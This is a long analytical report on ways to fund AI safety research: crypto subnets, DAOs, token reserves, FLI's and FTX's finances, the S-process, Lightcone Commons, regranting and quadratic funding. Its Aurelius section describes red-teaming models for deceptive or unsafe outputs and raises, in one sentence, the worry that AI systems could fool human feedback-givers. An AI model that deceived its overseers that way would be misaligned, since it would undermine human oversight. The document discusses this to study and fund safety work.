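Aurelius, on subnet 37, set out to collect examples of AI models behaving badly. Its *Protocol Architecture* describes a design in which miners write prompts that draw out deceptive, biased or unsafe answers and score those answers with automated tools. Validators repeat the test and decide whether the example is worth keeping. A body called the Tribunate writes the scoring rules, approves the tools and adjusts the rewards. Anyone who meets the performance standards can take part, but the Tribunate's members decide what counts as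 misaligned.

In February 2026 Aurelius published a different plan. Miners would compete to build simulated worlds in which AI agents face the consequences of their actions, and developers would train models on the resulting records. Aurelius says there is in principle "no upper bound" on how capable a model this could align. That is a very large claim for a method not yet shown to align anything, and in the same post Aurelius asked researchers how to check whether the data work.

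Aurelius has turned some of its ideas into working code. In 2026 it ran a competition with Macrocosmos, the company behind subnet 1, to find steering directions. Each is a list of 3,840 numbers added to a model's internal state while it writes, to push its output towards a chosen concept. Macrocosmos' *Aurelius Steering Competition* lists four concepts: birthday cake, medical disclaimers, positive sentiment and hedging. Miners submit a direction and a strength. Aurelius's scorer applies them to Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, runs the model on about 150 hidden prompts, and checks the answers with word lists and similar detectors. The miner with the best entry in each daily round receives the whole reward.

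The scorer's code is public, and miners' entries are published a day after submission. A larger dataset is harder to find. Aurelius' *Data Access* describes dashboards, downloads and search tools mostly as things the project "will support". No safety researcher outside Bittensor appears to have used the output of either Aurelius or Trishool in published work yet.

### The scoring problem

The steering competition shows why scoring is the weak point of these systems. If a miner steers the model too strongly, it repeats words on the right topic, which scores as a success on a word list. Aurelius therefore added a check in which an unsteered copy of the model judges whether each answer makes sense. Nonsense now scores zero, but the check also rejects about 15% to 20% of ordinary, unsteered answers.

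The scorer also penalizes pushing too hard, using the strength multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the direction's 3,840 numbers. At a strength of 12,000, a direction spread evenly over all 3,840 numbers keeps 26% of its score, while one of the same mathematical length that uses only 100 of them keeps 81%. This gives miners a reason to look for concentrated directions, whether or not those reveal more about how the model works. Even a perfect score for hedging might only mean that the model writes "perhaps" a lot, with no change in its confidence.

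These are repairable faults in a small, well-defined task. Most alignment research can't be tested nearly as well. An expert might need days to assess a paper's claim that a training method will prevent deception in future models, and might still be wrong. Agreement among validators is weak evidence that a score is right, because validators who all run the same faulty scorer will agree even when it is wrong.

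Paying experts to read everything would be too expensive. If 200 miners each submitted one piece of work a day and each piece took half an hour to review, the subnet would need 12 or 13 experts working eight hours every day, which is more people than the example group employs. A subnet could instead check a random sample. With $200,000 a year, or 5% of a $4 million emission, it could buy about 1,300 hours at the group's costs and review one submission in 27. That might deter obvious cheating, as the repeat readings of factory chimneys in Gujarat probably did, but only if the experts can tell good work from bad in half an hour.

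A commenter on Aurelius's first forum post took this worry further, asking whether the project "just moves from the ai alignment problem to the aurelius alignment problem". People would be judging and correcting behaviour that skilled attackers had drawn out of AI models. If AI systems became much better than people at attack, they could fool the people giving the feedback and drain their stake as well.

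Aurelius replied that miners compete against misaligned models, not against validators, and that validators would reward whatever the protocol treats as valuable. It then asked readers for an intelligent way to define "valuable". That definition is most of the problem, so the reply left the question largely unanswered.

Supporters of token-funded research have better arguments than that one. Anyone can take part without credentials, connections or waiting five months for a funding round, and no single donor can end the work by changing priorities. Many independent attackers may also find weaknesses that a small team would miss. In TAO Daily's *Aurelius (Subnet 37) Analyzes the Case for Decentralized AI Alignment*, Aurelius's founder, McCaffrey, argues that collecting people's ratings of AI answers has become too slow, expensive and shallow for modern models.

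Open entry and scale help with jobs like finding ways past a guard, where a good idea can come from anyone and a computer can check it. They are drawbacks where checking is hard, because a larger crowd will find and exploit the scorer's mistakes sooner. The claim about a single funder is only partly right, because a subnet doesn't depend on one donor but does depend on its owner, a few large stakeholders and the price of its alpha token.

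### Spending a treasury by vote

In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, the people who hold its crypto tokens decide how to spend its money, instead of a scoring formula. Someone proposes spending, such as a $3 million grant to the example group. Holders then vote, usually over a few days and with one vote per token. Those who don't want to read proposals can delegate their votes to somebody else. The proposal passes if most votes support it and turnout reaches a minimum, called a quorum. Software may then release the money automatically, or a few trusted people may have to sign for it.

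Voting deals with the scoring problem by letting people use their judgement. But a holder with 0.01% of the votes has almost no reason to spend a day reading a technical proposal, so most holders don't vote, and a few large ones decide. Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain records, looked at ten large DAOs in 2022 and found that fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. Some of those holders may be exchanges holding tokens for many customers, so the true concentration could be lower. Quorums are often low too. Uniswap, a crypto exchange governed by holders of its token, requires votes in favour from only 4% of the total token supply.

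Low turnout makes it cheap to buy a majority. Suppose a DAO has a treasury of $10 million and 10 million crypto tokens worth $1 each, and that holders of 5% of the tokens normally vote. Someone could buy slightly more than 500,000 tokens for about $500,000, outvote the usual voters, award themselves $3 million, and then sell the tokens. Borrowing the tokens for a week instead might cost a few thousand dollars. Defences include delaying payment, which gives other holders time to organise, and giving the losing side a right to leave with its share of the treasury. MolochDAO, which gives grants for work on the Ethereum blockchain, pioneered that exit right.

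In July 2024 a group led by one large holder narrowly won a vote to move about $24 million from the treasury of Compound, a crypto lending service, into a scheme the group had designed. The group dropped the plan only after other participants protested and negotiated.

The best-known research DAO is VitaDAO, which funds early research on ageing. Its first project, in 2021, was a University of Copenhagen laboratory's search for existing drugs that extend life. In January 2023 VitaDAO raised $4.1 million from investors including Pfizer's venture arm, and by then it had put more than $3 million into research. So a DAO can fund laboratories, though VitaDAO's spending over roughly its first 18 months was about what the example group spends in a year.

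VitaDAO often receives a share of the intellectual property in return for its money, and a successful drug could be very valuable. Alignment research rarely produces anything comparable to sell. A DAO for AI safety would need token holders willing to give their money away, who would be much like ordinary donors with a more complicated way of choosing grants.

### Securities law

American courts use a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case about orange groves to decide whether something is an investment contract, and therefore a security. It qualifies if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from other people's efforts. In 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that crypto tokens sold by an early project called The DAO met this test.

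If the example group sold its own crypto tokens and told buyers that its research would raise the tokens' price, the sale would probably count as a securities offering too. The group would have to register the offering or find an exemption, and many exemptions limit who can buy. If it did neither, buyers might be able to demand their money back. American regulators have been friendlier to crypto since 2025 and lawmakers have been rewriting the rules, so a group would need current legal advice. The European Union has its own rules, which require many issuers to publish a detailed disclosure document.

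A group that only receives crypto tokens for its work faces fewer of these problems than one that issues them. But if it takes part in a DAO that has not set up a legal entity, a court may treat the DAO as a partnership or association and hold active members responsible for the DAO's debts.

### The five questions for token money

| Question | Owning a subnet | Grant from a DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who can end the money? | Traders, by selling, or Bittensor, by switching off the subnet's share of TAO | Holders, by voting against renewal or, under some rules, by stopping payments early |
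| Who picks the work? | The owner sets the task, and miners follow the scorer | The group proposes, and large holders and delegates decide |
| Who controls publication? | The owner, within the subnet's rules | The group, unless the DAO takes rights to the results |
| Who gains from a given finding? | Anyone holding the subnet's alpha, if the finding attracts buyers | Holders, if it raises the value of their crypto tokens |
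| How long does the money last? | As long as the price holds up | As long as the grant, or less if the DAO pays in its own falling crypto token |

The example group could avoid most of the risks of ownership by competing as a miner in another group's subnet. It would pay a registration fee instead of $345,000, and would have nothing to sell to investors. But if the subnet's emission were $4 million a year, miners would receive 41% of it, or $1.64 million, which is $8,200 each if 200 miners share it equally. If each day's reward went to one winner, as in the steering competition, the group would have to win on 67 days of the year to pay for one researcher.

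## Keeping reserves in tokens or shares

A reserve is money an organisation owns and can spend in later years. With $30 million in the bank, the example group could work for ten years without raising more. During that time, its work would not depend on a donor renewing a grant, a minister keeping the same priorities, or a company continuing to fund it after an embarrassing finding.

The same reserve removes a check on the people in charge. A group that needs another grant has to show an outside funder what it did with the last one. If it has enough money for ten years, its directors answer mostly to themselves, because nonprofit boards usually choose their own new members. In the United States, a state's attorney general can intervene if money is misused, but not because the research has become less valuable.

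Large gifts to AI safety often come from people who got rich on one asset, and may arrive as that asset. The biggest examples are the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the Anthropic founders' pledged shares. The recipient has to estimate what the gift would actually sell for, then decide how much of it to keep.

### Why a quoted value is not money

A quoted price comes from recent trades, most of them small. Valuing a large holding at that price assumes that somebody would pay it for the whole holding. Whether anyone would depends on market depth, which is how much can be sold before the price drops noticeably.

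Many crypto tokens trade in automated markets, where people trade with a shared pool of tokens and dollars, and a formula sets the price. The most common formula, the constant-product rule, keeps the number of dollars times the number of tokens the same after every trade. Suppose a pool holds $10 million and 10 million tokens. The quoted price is $1, and the product, counting both in millions, is 10 × 10 = 100.

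Suppose a charity sells the pool 10 million tokens with a quoted value of $10 million. The pool then holds 20 million tokens. To keep the product at 100, it must hold 100 ÷ 20 = $5 million, so the charity receives the other $5 million. If the charity sells 30 million tokens instead, the pool holds 40 million tokens and 100 ÷ 40 = $2.5 million, and the charity receives $7.5 million. In general, selling *s* million tokens brings in 10 × *s* ÷ (10 + *s*) million dollars. This ignores fees and assumes no new buyers.

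| Quoted value of tokens sold | Cash received | Average price | Quoted price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5m | $0.48m | $0.95 | $0.91 |
| $10m | $5m | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| $30m | $7.5m | $0.25 | $0.06 |

No sale can bring in more than the $10 million in the pool. Selling part of a holding also lowers the quoted value of the rest. A charity that held 30 million tokens, recorded in its accounts at $30 million, and sold 10 million of them would have $5 million in cash and 20 million tokens quoted at a total of $5 million.

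Under the formula, selling in small pieces brings in the same total as selling all at once, unless new buyers arrive between the sales and push the price back up. In popular markets they usually do, so large sellers spread their sales over days or weeks and accept the risk that the price falls for some other reason in the meantime.

Stock exchanges don't use this formula, but a large seller there also gets lower prices as the sale goes on, because the highest bids are filled first. Shares in a private company can be even harder to sell, because the company may have to approve the buyer. After a company lists on a stock market, early shareholders often have to wait about six months before they can sell.

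### The Future of Life Institute's Shiba Inu tokens

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Boston nonprofit behind the first grants programme in 2015, had never reported more than $3.3 million in annual revenue before 2021, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Then Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, gave it Shiba Inu crypto tokens valued at $665.8 million. The token began as a joke, and its creators had sent Buterin about half of the supply without asking him. After the price rose steeply, he gave large amounts to charity in May 2021.

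Buterin expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for its share. By his account it got about $500 million, at least 20 times what he expected but still about a quarter less than the quoted value. The 2021 tax return roughly fits his figure, since it records a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets. The pool calculation would have given far too low an estimate because Shiba Inu was attracting many new buyers, though FLI could hardly have known that they would keep coming.

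The Future of Life Institute began 2022 with $537.1 million and ended it with $11.6 million. According to its *Statements of Financial Position*, it granted $372.7 million to charities and lost $150.8 million on its investments that year. The statements don't break down what it held, but shares and crypto both fell sharply in 2022.

About half of that grant money went to two new organisations run by people from FLI's board. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile based on tax filings, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from Lightcone Commons, and $25 million to the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but the recipients' own filings date them to 2022, as shown by Siviq for the Lightcone Foundation and Cause IQ for the Future of Life Foundation.

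Outside groups got much less. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes a selection of five grants totaling $3.7 million, including $1 million to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Neither the annual report nor Kindora's list names a recipient for more than $160 million of the rest. This gap in the convenient sources doesn't prove secrecy, because American charities have to list their large grants in their full tax returns. But the annual report could have filled the gap. Its spending table shows a total of $4.4 million for "FLI activities" and leaves out the grants, which made up about 98% of the year's expenses.

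### Who now decides whether FLI gets money

Much of the money has since come back to FLI. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* reports that Lightcone gave FLI $4.25 million and then $21.05 million, and the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 list the same two sums as gifts of investments. In 2025 Lightcone gave $45.2 million, over 99% of FLI's revenue. FLI ended that year with $4.3 million in net assets, enough for about five weeks at the rate it was spending.

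FLI therefore has one funder that could close it by refusing to give more money, as do many of Coefficient Giving's grantees. The difference is that FLI has shared directors with its funder, Lightcone. Lightcone's first tax return listed four voting directors: Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. All four were also directors of FLI, which paid all but Tallinn in 2022. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married. Lightcone counted one of the four as independent. Aguirre, FLI's executive director, was still on both boards when auditors signed FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025.

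Charities often set up a related foundation to hold their reserves, and nothing in these filings suggests that anyone misused the money. Lightcone has a policy on conflicts of interest and reported that it had identified none in 2022. Still, if FLI's work got worse, the people best placed to cut its budget would be those who run it.

Some of the money is harder to trace because Lightcone put $10 million into a donor-advised fund in 2022. This is a charitable account whose donor gives up legal ownership of the money but can still recommend grants. The charity that hosts such accounts publishes its grants but doesn't have to disclose which account paid for each one. Lightcone told the tax authorities that it "closely advises and monitors" how this fund spends its money, but outsiders can't verify that.

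### What an unconditional gift leaves each side

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes Buterin's gift as "large and unconditional" and credits it with helping to guarantee the institute's independence. The institute accepts no money from big technology companies or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Its behaviour fits the claim of independence, since it has published criticism that few groups hoping for AI companies' money would publish. In 2024 an expert panel it convened graded the safety practices of six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found serious shortcomings at all of them.

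The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also used its freedom to lobby for the EU's AI Act and for SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), it counts itself among the most significant groups in AI policy. Its spending on marketing and communications rose from just under $1 million in 2023 to $5.8 million in 2025.

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from this political advocacy. CoinDesk (2026) reports that he had raised his concerns with FLI on "several occasions" before going public, and that he thought FLI had moved away from the approach he believed in. FLI did not immediately respond to CoinDesk's questions. FLI states on its finances page that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Tallinn is the one donor it names as having influence, because he sits on the board.

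Buterin and FLI probably both have a point. FLI dates its AI policy work to 2017, four years before the gift, so a donor who looked would have found it. But that work has since changed from a handful of people writing to the European Commission into a campaign with a marketing budget of nearly $6 million, and the gift helped to pay for the change. Because the gift was unconditional, Buterin cannot stop, redirect or recover the money, though he can still criticise how FLI spends it, and he has.

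FLI has lost a little goodwill but no income. If Buterin had been funding it year by year, it would have had to choose between its advocacy and his next payment. Its freedom from that choice is good only if its directors are right about the advocacy, and no outsider with money at stake is in a position to question them about it.

A donor in Buterin's position could have attached conditions, such as restricting the money to research or releasing it in instalments. But lawyers take weeks to draft such terms, and the price might have collapsed in days. He also thought he was giving away $25 million at most, too little to justify an elaborate contract. As a compromise, a one-page agreement could have let FLI sell immediately and spend the first $25 million as it liked, with anything above that going into a separate account for purposes the two sides would settle later. If Buterin's guess had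 been right, FLI would have been free to spend all the money.

### The FTX Future Fund

People who relied on the FTX Future Fund were exposed to a single asset that they didn't own. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX, launched the fund with colleagues in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million. The fund had no endowment, so the money for each payment had to come from Bankman-Fried's businesses, and his fortune was mostly FTX shares and crypto tokens.

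In early November 2022 a leaked balance sheet showed that his trading firm, Alameda Research, had $14.6 billion in assets. About $5.8 billion of that was FTT, a crypto token that FTX had created. Nobody could have sold more than a small part of such a holding near the quoted price. A rival exchange then announced that it would sell its FTT, and the price fell by about 90% within a week. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, which FTX couldn't repay because Alameda had been using them. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

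Grantees with unpaid grants had to find other donors or lay off staff. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited them to apply for replacement funding.

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to give it back. When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can sue to recover gifts it made while it was insolvent, typically going back two years under federal law and often four under state law. A supplier who sold the company something at a fair price can usually keep the payment, but a charity gave nothing in exchange, so it may have to repay the gift even if it acted in good faith.

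Effective Ventures, the group of charities that then included CEA, agreed in 2023 to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research nonprofit, had volunteered soon after the collapse to return the $1.25 million it had received. The estate also went to court for information about $6.5 million that FTX had given the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit.

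Suppose the fund had promised the example group $6 million over two years and had paid $3 million, and the group had spent $2 million of that by the time FTX failed. The group would lose the unpaid $3 million. It might also have to return the $3 million it had received, with only $1 million left. Asking for the whole $6 million in advance would have reduced the unpaid amount the group lost but increased the amount it might have to return.

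FTX was a fraud, and an honest donor whose shares fall is much less likely to leave grantees with claims like these. Unpaid grants are a more general risk, because any donor may be unable to honor a pledge if the asset behind it loses value. A group whose donor holds a single company's shares in effect has a reserve in those shares that it cannot sell.

### The example group's $30 million

Suppose the example group's $30 million arrives as one asset, either a crypto token or the shares of one company. At the start of each year, the group sells enough to cover that year's $3 million. During the first year, the price falls 70%. For simplicity, the price then stays at that level, cash earns no interest, and the group can always sell at the quoted price.

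If it kept everything in the asset, the $27 million left after the first withdrawal would shrink to $8.1 million, enough for another 2.7 years. If it sold half on the first day and spent the cash first, it would have $12 million in cash and $4.5 million in the asset, a total of $16.5 million, enough for another 5.5 years.

| | Keep everything | Sell half at once | Sell everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|
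| Left after a 70% fall | $8.1m | $16.5m | $27m |
| Further years at $3m | 2.7 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Left if the price triples instead | $81m | $57m | $27m |
| Further years at $3m | 27 | 19 | 9 |

If both outcomes are equally likely, keeping everything funds the group for an average of about 15 further years, compared with 9 for selling everything. But the earlier years are worth more. A group that closes in its fourth year loses its staff, its unfinished work and any influence it had built up. Funding for a 20th year is easy to replace, because other donors will have had two decades to notice the group. Anyone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within ten years should value money for the 2040s even less.

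A spending rule sets in advance how much the group may withdraw. With a limit of 10% of the reserve's current value, the group that kept everything could spend only $810,000 in its second year. Its reserve would last, but it could keep only three of its ten staff. The group that sold half could spend $1.65 million and keep five.

Universities often use a smoother rule. Yale's has long given most of the weight to the previous year's spending and the rest to a percentage of the endowment. With weights of 80% and 20%, and the same 10% rate, the group that kept everything could spend $2.56 million in its second year (0.8 × $3 million plus 0.2 × $810,000). It would lose one or two people instead of seven, but it would nearly exhaust the reserve by the end of the fifth year, because the rule cuts spending more slowly than the reserve shrinks. Smoothing works well for a diversified endowment that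 falls by 20% and recovers, but badly for a single asset that falls by 70% and stays down.

### Four rules, and what each costs

The simplest protection is to sell a donated asset on receipt, or over a few weeks if the market is thin. Selling also keeps the example group from having the same conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation. With $30 million in OpenAI shares, the group would lose $300,000, or two average salaries, if one of its findings lowered the share price by 1%.

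Selling early can mean missing large gains. FTX bought Anthropic shares for $500 million, and its bankruptcy estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, at prices that valued the company at roughly $17 billion. By November 2026 Anthropic was worth more than 80 times that, although each old share had risen by less because of dilution. The estate owed money to customers and had good reason not to risk holding the shares. A charity with salaries to pay is in a similar position, even if its directors are criticized for years for selling.

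A second precaution is to keep two years' spending, $6 million for the example group, in cash or short-term government debt. The cash should be spread across banks, since American deposit insurance normally covers $250,000 per bank. If the rest of the reserve earns 7% a year and this part earns 4%, the precaution costs $180,000 a year in lost returns, slightly more than one researcher's salary. The group then never has to sell in the month of a crash, and it has about two years to find new funders. FLI can manage with a few weeks' cash because Lightcone keeps paying.

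The board should also put its spending limit in writing before it needs one, while nobody's job depends on the decision. For example, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain and holds much of its wealth in Ethereum's own crypto token, used to spend about 15% of its remaining funds each year. With no growth, that would halve its reserve in a little over four years. In a 2026 post carried by Moomoo, Buterin explained that the foundation was moving towards spending 5% a year after 2030, and was cutting its 2026 budget by roughly 40% to get there. At the 5% rate, the reserve would take more than 13 years to halve.

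A 5% limit would let the example group spend only $1.5 million of its $30 million a year, enough for five people. Such a limit suits an organisation that wants to last forever. A safety group that expects the crucial decisions about AI within a few years might reasonably choose 20% and plan to close, provided it tells its staff.

These limits mean little if the people who benefit from breaking them can vote among themselves to change them. Most of the directors should therefore be independent. At a minimum, they should not be paid by the organisation, be related to anyone it pays, or sit on the board of a body it funds. If a separate foundation holds the reserve, a majority of its directors should have no role in the group that spends it. Three of Lightcone's original four directors would have failed these tests on pay alone, and Tallinn would have failed because he also sat on FLI's board.

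Independent directors will usually know less about AI safety than the founders, and they will slow decisions down. They may weaken the mission, or push for low-risk, respectable projects that a donor would have paid for anyway. Qualified people with no ties to the field's few funders and companies are scarce, and if the founders choose the directors, they may pick friends. An outside body, such as a university or a scientific society, could appoint some of the directors instead, though it might bring its own priorities.

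## Deciding which projects get the money

Every funder, whether a donor, a ministry or the board of a reserve, has to decide how to choose projects, and that decision is separate from where the money comes from. A billionaire can let thousands of strangers decide how to spend a fortune, and a government can leave most of a budget to one official, as ARIA does with its programme directors. Funders can also choose before the work starts, by judging people and plans, or wait and pay for results.

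Most funders have a few people read applications and choose projects before the work begins. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications, and that it turned down some great ideas because it couldn't evaluate them deeply enough to be comfortable funding them. Most alternatives try to extend this kind of judgement to more projects or to do without it.

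### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses an "S-process", short for "simulation process", in which several evaluators each estimate how much good the next dollar would do for a project at different funding levels, such as $0, $100,000 and $1 million. The estimates form a curve that normally slopes downwards, because a project's first researcher matters more than its tenth. The evaluators adjust their curves as they discuss the applications. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the funder also states how much it values following each evaluator's advice.

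Software turns the curves into grants. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the basic rule, which is that everyone takes turns giving to the project they value most, given what each project has already received.

Suppose a donor splits $2 million equally between two evaluators, Ada and Ben, who are considering the example group and a team of mathematicians. The table shows how much good they think each extra dollar would do, on a scale from 0 to 10.

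| | Group's first $1m | Group's second $1m | Mathematicians' first $1m | Mathematicians' second $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |

Ada gives her $1 million to the mathematicians and Ben gives his to the group. If the donor had used the averages instead, the group would have received the whole $2 million, because its second million averages 5 and the mathematicians' first million averages only 4.5.

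The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone likes, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. This helps odd ideas, which committees tend to reject. It also means that one evaluator's mistake is enough to fund a bad project, even if another evaluator gives it a zero.

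As a partial counterweight, SFF added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's curves. It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way. MIRI got almost all of its $1.6 million from the three evaluators of one specialised group, the Freedom Track, and only $46,000 from the six in the Main Track. The Main Track evaluators may have seen that others had already filled most of the gap, so the small amount doesn't necessarily mean they thought little of MIRI.

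This also creates the main way to cheat. If Ada and Ben both love the example group, Ada can mark it at zero, let Ben pay for it, and spend her own share elsewhere. Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF evaluator four times, says that people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious, and that SFF shuts out those who try. This is believable for a dozen people who know one another, but such a rule would be harder to enforce among hundreds.

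The curves continue beyond the point where the money runs out, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could publish a second list for outside donors after its 2025 round, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). SFF also offered about $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations as matching pledges, which a group could collect only by raising money elsewhere. At a one-to-one rate, the example group would have to raise $500,000 from other donors to receive $500,000 from SFF. Applicants who accepted these terms got a boost in the calculation, since each SFF dollar would bring in money from other donors. The pledges give groups a reason to find more donors, but a new group with no other supporters may get nothing from them.

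### SFF's 2026 round

SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round, compared with its forecast of $14 million to $28 million. Not all of the recommended money is for AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counted about $29 million of the previous year's $34.33 million as AI funding.

The three evaluators on SFF's Freedom Track directed $31.2 million, about half of the round, although SFF had expected the track to direct $2 million to $4 million. The larger Main Track directed $13.5 million. The Freedom Track had also far exceeded its forecast in 2025, so the forecasts were a poor guide for applicants choosing a track. The funders decide how far to trust each evaluator, and their confidence in a few people probably explains much of the difference.

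The evaluators were short of time. Mowshowitz writes that they had over 200 applications to assess after a preliminary filter, and SFF expects the job to take 30 hours. That leaves about nine minutes per application, including discussions. He has consistently worked more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and thought the process was "clearly breaking down". He still rates it well overall and says that software improvements made during the round helped.

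Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the round, did not forward some of the applications that the evaluators had recommended. It set up an advisory panel of nine outside organisations to comment on grants whose likely benefits and harms were disputed. According to Manifund, the company later said that its earlier messages had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants.

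An outside panel is a reasonable check on a process that lets one enthusiast fund a project. But SFF has named only four of the nine members, and in its 2025 announcement it recommended money for three of those four: FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation. Groups that may apply to SFF again were commenting on other applicants. They may have been fair, and anyone who knows the field well enough to advise probably needs funding from someone in it.

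A different weakness appeared when SFF withdrew a recommendation over a researcher's public statements. He had already received a speculation grant, but the funders refused to pay the rest. The curves record what evaluators think of a project but don't replace background checks, and SFF was still deciding about this recipient after announcing its recommendation. The example group shouldn't hire anyone based on a published recommendation.

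### Sharing the bill through Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Lightcone Commons, whose staff worked on SFF's software, opened the S-process to more donors. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year can join. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* starts from the problem that donors would rather let others give first. Investors want to be first into a good company because they get more shares for their money, but if somebody else pays for the obvious projects, donors can spend their own money on the things that only they care about.

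The platform makes donors who want the same project split its cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one donor is giving $20 million and another $5 million, and both want to fund the example group's $3 million project, they pay $2.4 million and $600,000. Donors can see the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money, and can follow or ignore an evaluator's advice.

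Donors pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators they follow. The example group's grant would cost its donors an extra $150,000. Someone giving away $1 million would pay $50,000, which is cheap because it wouldn't be enough to hire a competent grantmaker. A donor giving $30 million would pay $1.5 million at the full rate, enough to hire a small staff, but the platform charges large donors less.

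Paying evaluators a percentage of the money donors entrust to them should attract better evaluators and get more hours out of them. However, an evaluator who earns 2% of that money can earn more by agreeing with rich donors as well as by choosing good projects. Lightcone Commons shows donors the evaluators' records to help them tell which evaluators judge well. Good records will take years to build up, because nobody knows yet which of this year's safety projects will matter.

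Lightcone Commons also deals with two of SFF's problems. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, whereas SFF asked them to look at everything. The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, also promises no vetoes on evaluators' recommendations. That protects unpopular applicants from a nervous administrator, but it removes one of the few chances to stop a harmful grant and leaves donors to catch it.

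Applying to Lightcone Commons is quick. *Apply for funding* lists four required sections, and applicants can edit their answers after submitting them. The platform promised its first recommendations by around 23 October 2026 but had published no results by 1 November. It has since announced that the grants are decided. Mowshowitz strongly recommends the platform, but he is one of its evaluators and will earn fees from it. No published trial seems to have compared the S-process with an ordinary panel judging the same applications.

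### Giving individuals their own budgets

In regranting, a funder gives a budget to each of several people it trusts, and each decides alone which grants to make. For example, one of Manifund's regrantors leads a $500,000 fund that mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within a week.

SFF's speculation grants are a large version of the same thing. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. In past rounds, over 95% of the applications that SFF's evaluators considered had already won a speculation grant, so an applicant who can't interest any of the 40 people who control these budgets has very little chance of getting a full evaluation.

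Regranting is attractive because it is fast and draws on local knowledge. A regrantor who has worked with a young researcher knows things about them that wouldn't appear on an application form. But people mostly know their friends and colleagues, so the money tends to stay in the same circles, and a regrantor can easily mistake liking someone for knowing that they're good.

Because regrantors don't need one another's agreement, a harmful project can also be likely to get funded even when each of them is careful. Suppose 40 regrantors look at such a project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it's a good idea. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The figure would be lower if they talked to one another first.

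Manifund's remedy is to post proposals and grants on its website, so others can object or spot a grant to a regrantor's housemate. This doesn't suit some projects, such as one to find new ways of attacking a model. At Lightcone Commons, "direct grantors" can pay a project at once, and the next round repays them out of whatever it allocates to that project. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor presumably has less to give next time. This rewards grantors for picking projects that the other evaluators will like, which checks favouritism but also discourages them from backing anything that only they understand.

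### Matching many small gifts

Quadratic funding uses a crowd in place of experts. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018, and Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, has used it since 2019. People give to projects they like, and a sponsor adds money from a matching pool. To find a project's total, take the square root of each gift, add the roots together and square the sum:

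total = (√gift₁ + √gift₂ + … + √giftₙ)²

A project that receives a hundred gifts of $10 gets (100 × √10)², or $100,000, of which the donors supply $1,000 and the pool supplies $99,000. A project that receives a single gift of $1,000 gets (√1,000)², or $1,000, so the pool adds nothing.

Customers pay too little for safety research because each counts only their own benefit, and the formula addresses the same problem among donors. With 100 equal donors, an extra dollar from one of them raises the project's total by about $100. If a donor gains two cents from each extra dollar in the project's budget, giving a dollar isn't worth it without the formula, but with the formula it brings them about $2 of benefit. In theory, if everyone acts on their real preferences and the pool is big enough, the project gets the amount that is best for the whole group.

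The formula is vulnerable to fraud because it treats each account as a separate donor, and accounts are easy to make. Someone with $1,000 can open 100 false accounts, give $10 from each to their own project, and claim the $99,000 match. Real pools are limited, so this can take money from other projects. Suppose a $100,000 pool has to match both the fraudster's project and the example group, which has 100 real donors giving $10 each. Each is due $99,000, so the sponsor scales both matches down to $50,000. The fraudster turns $1,000 into $51,000, and the group loses almost half of its match.

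Gitcoin responded by checking identities, giving more matching money to people who could link their accounts to other evidence that they were real. This stops fake accounts that are easy to create, but it doesn't stop 100 real friends from agreeing to support one another's projects. Gitcoin has therefore reduced the match when the same people keep giving to the same projects. This can penalize honest donors, such as 50 alignment researchers who all rate the same three groups highly because they have read the work.

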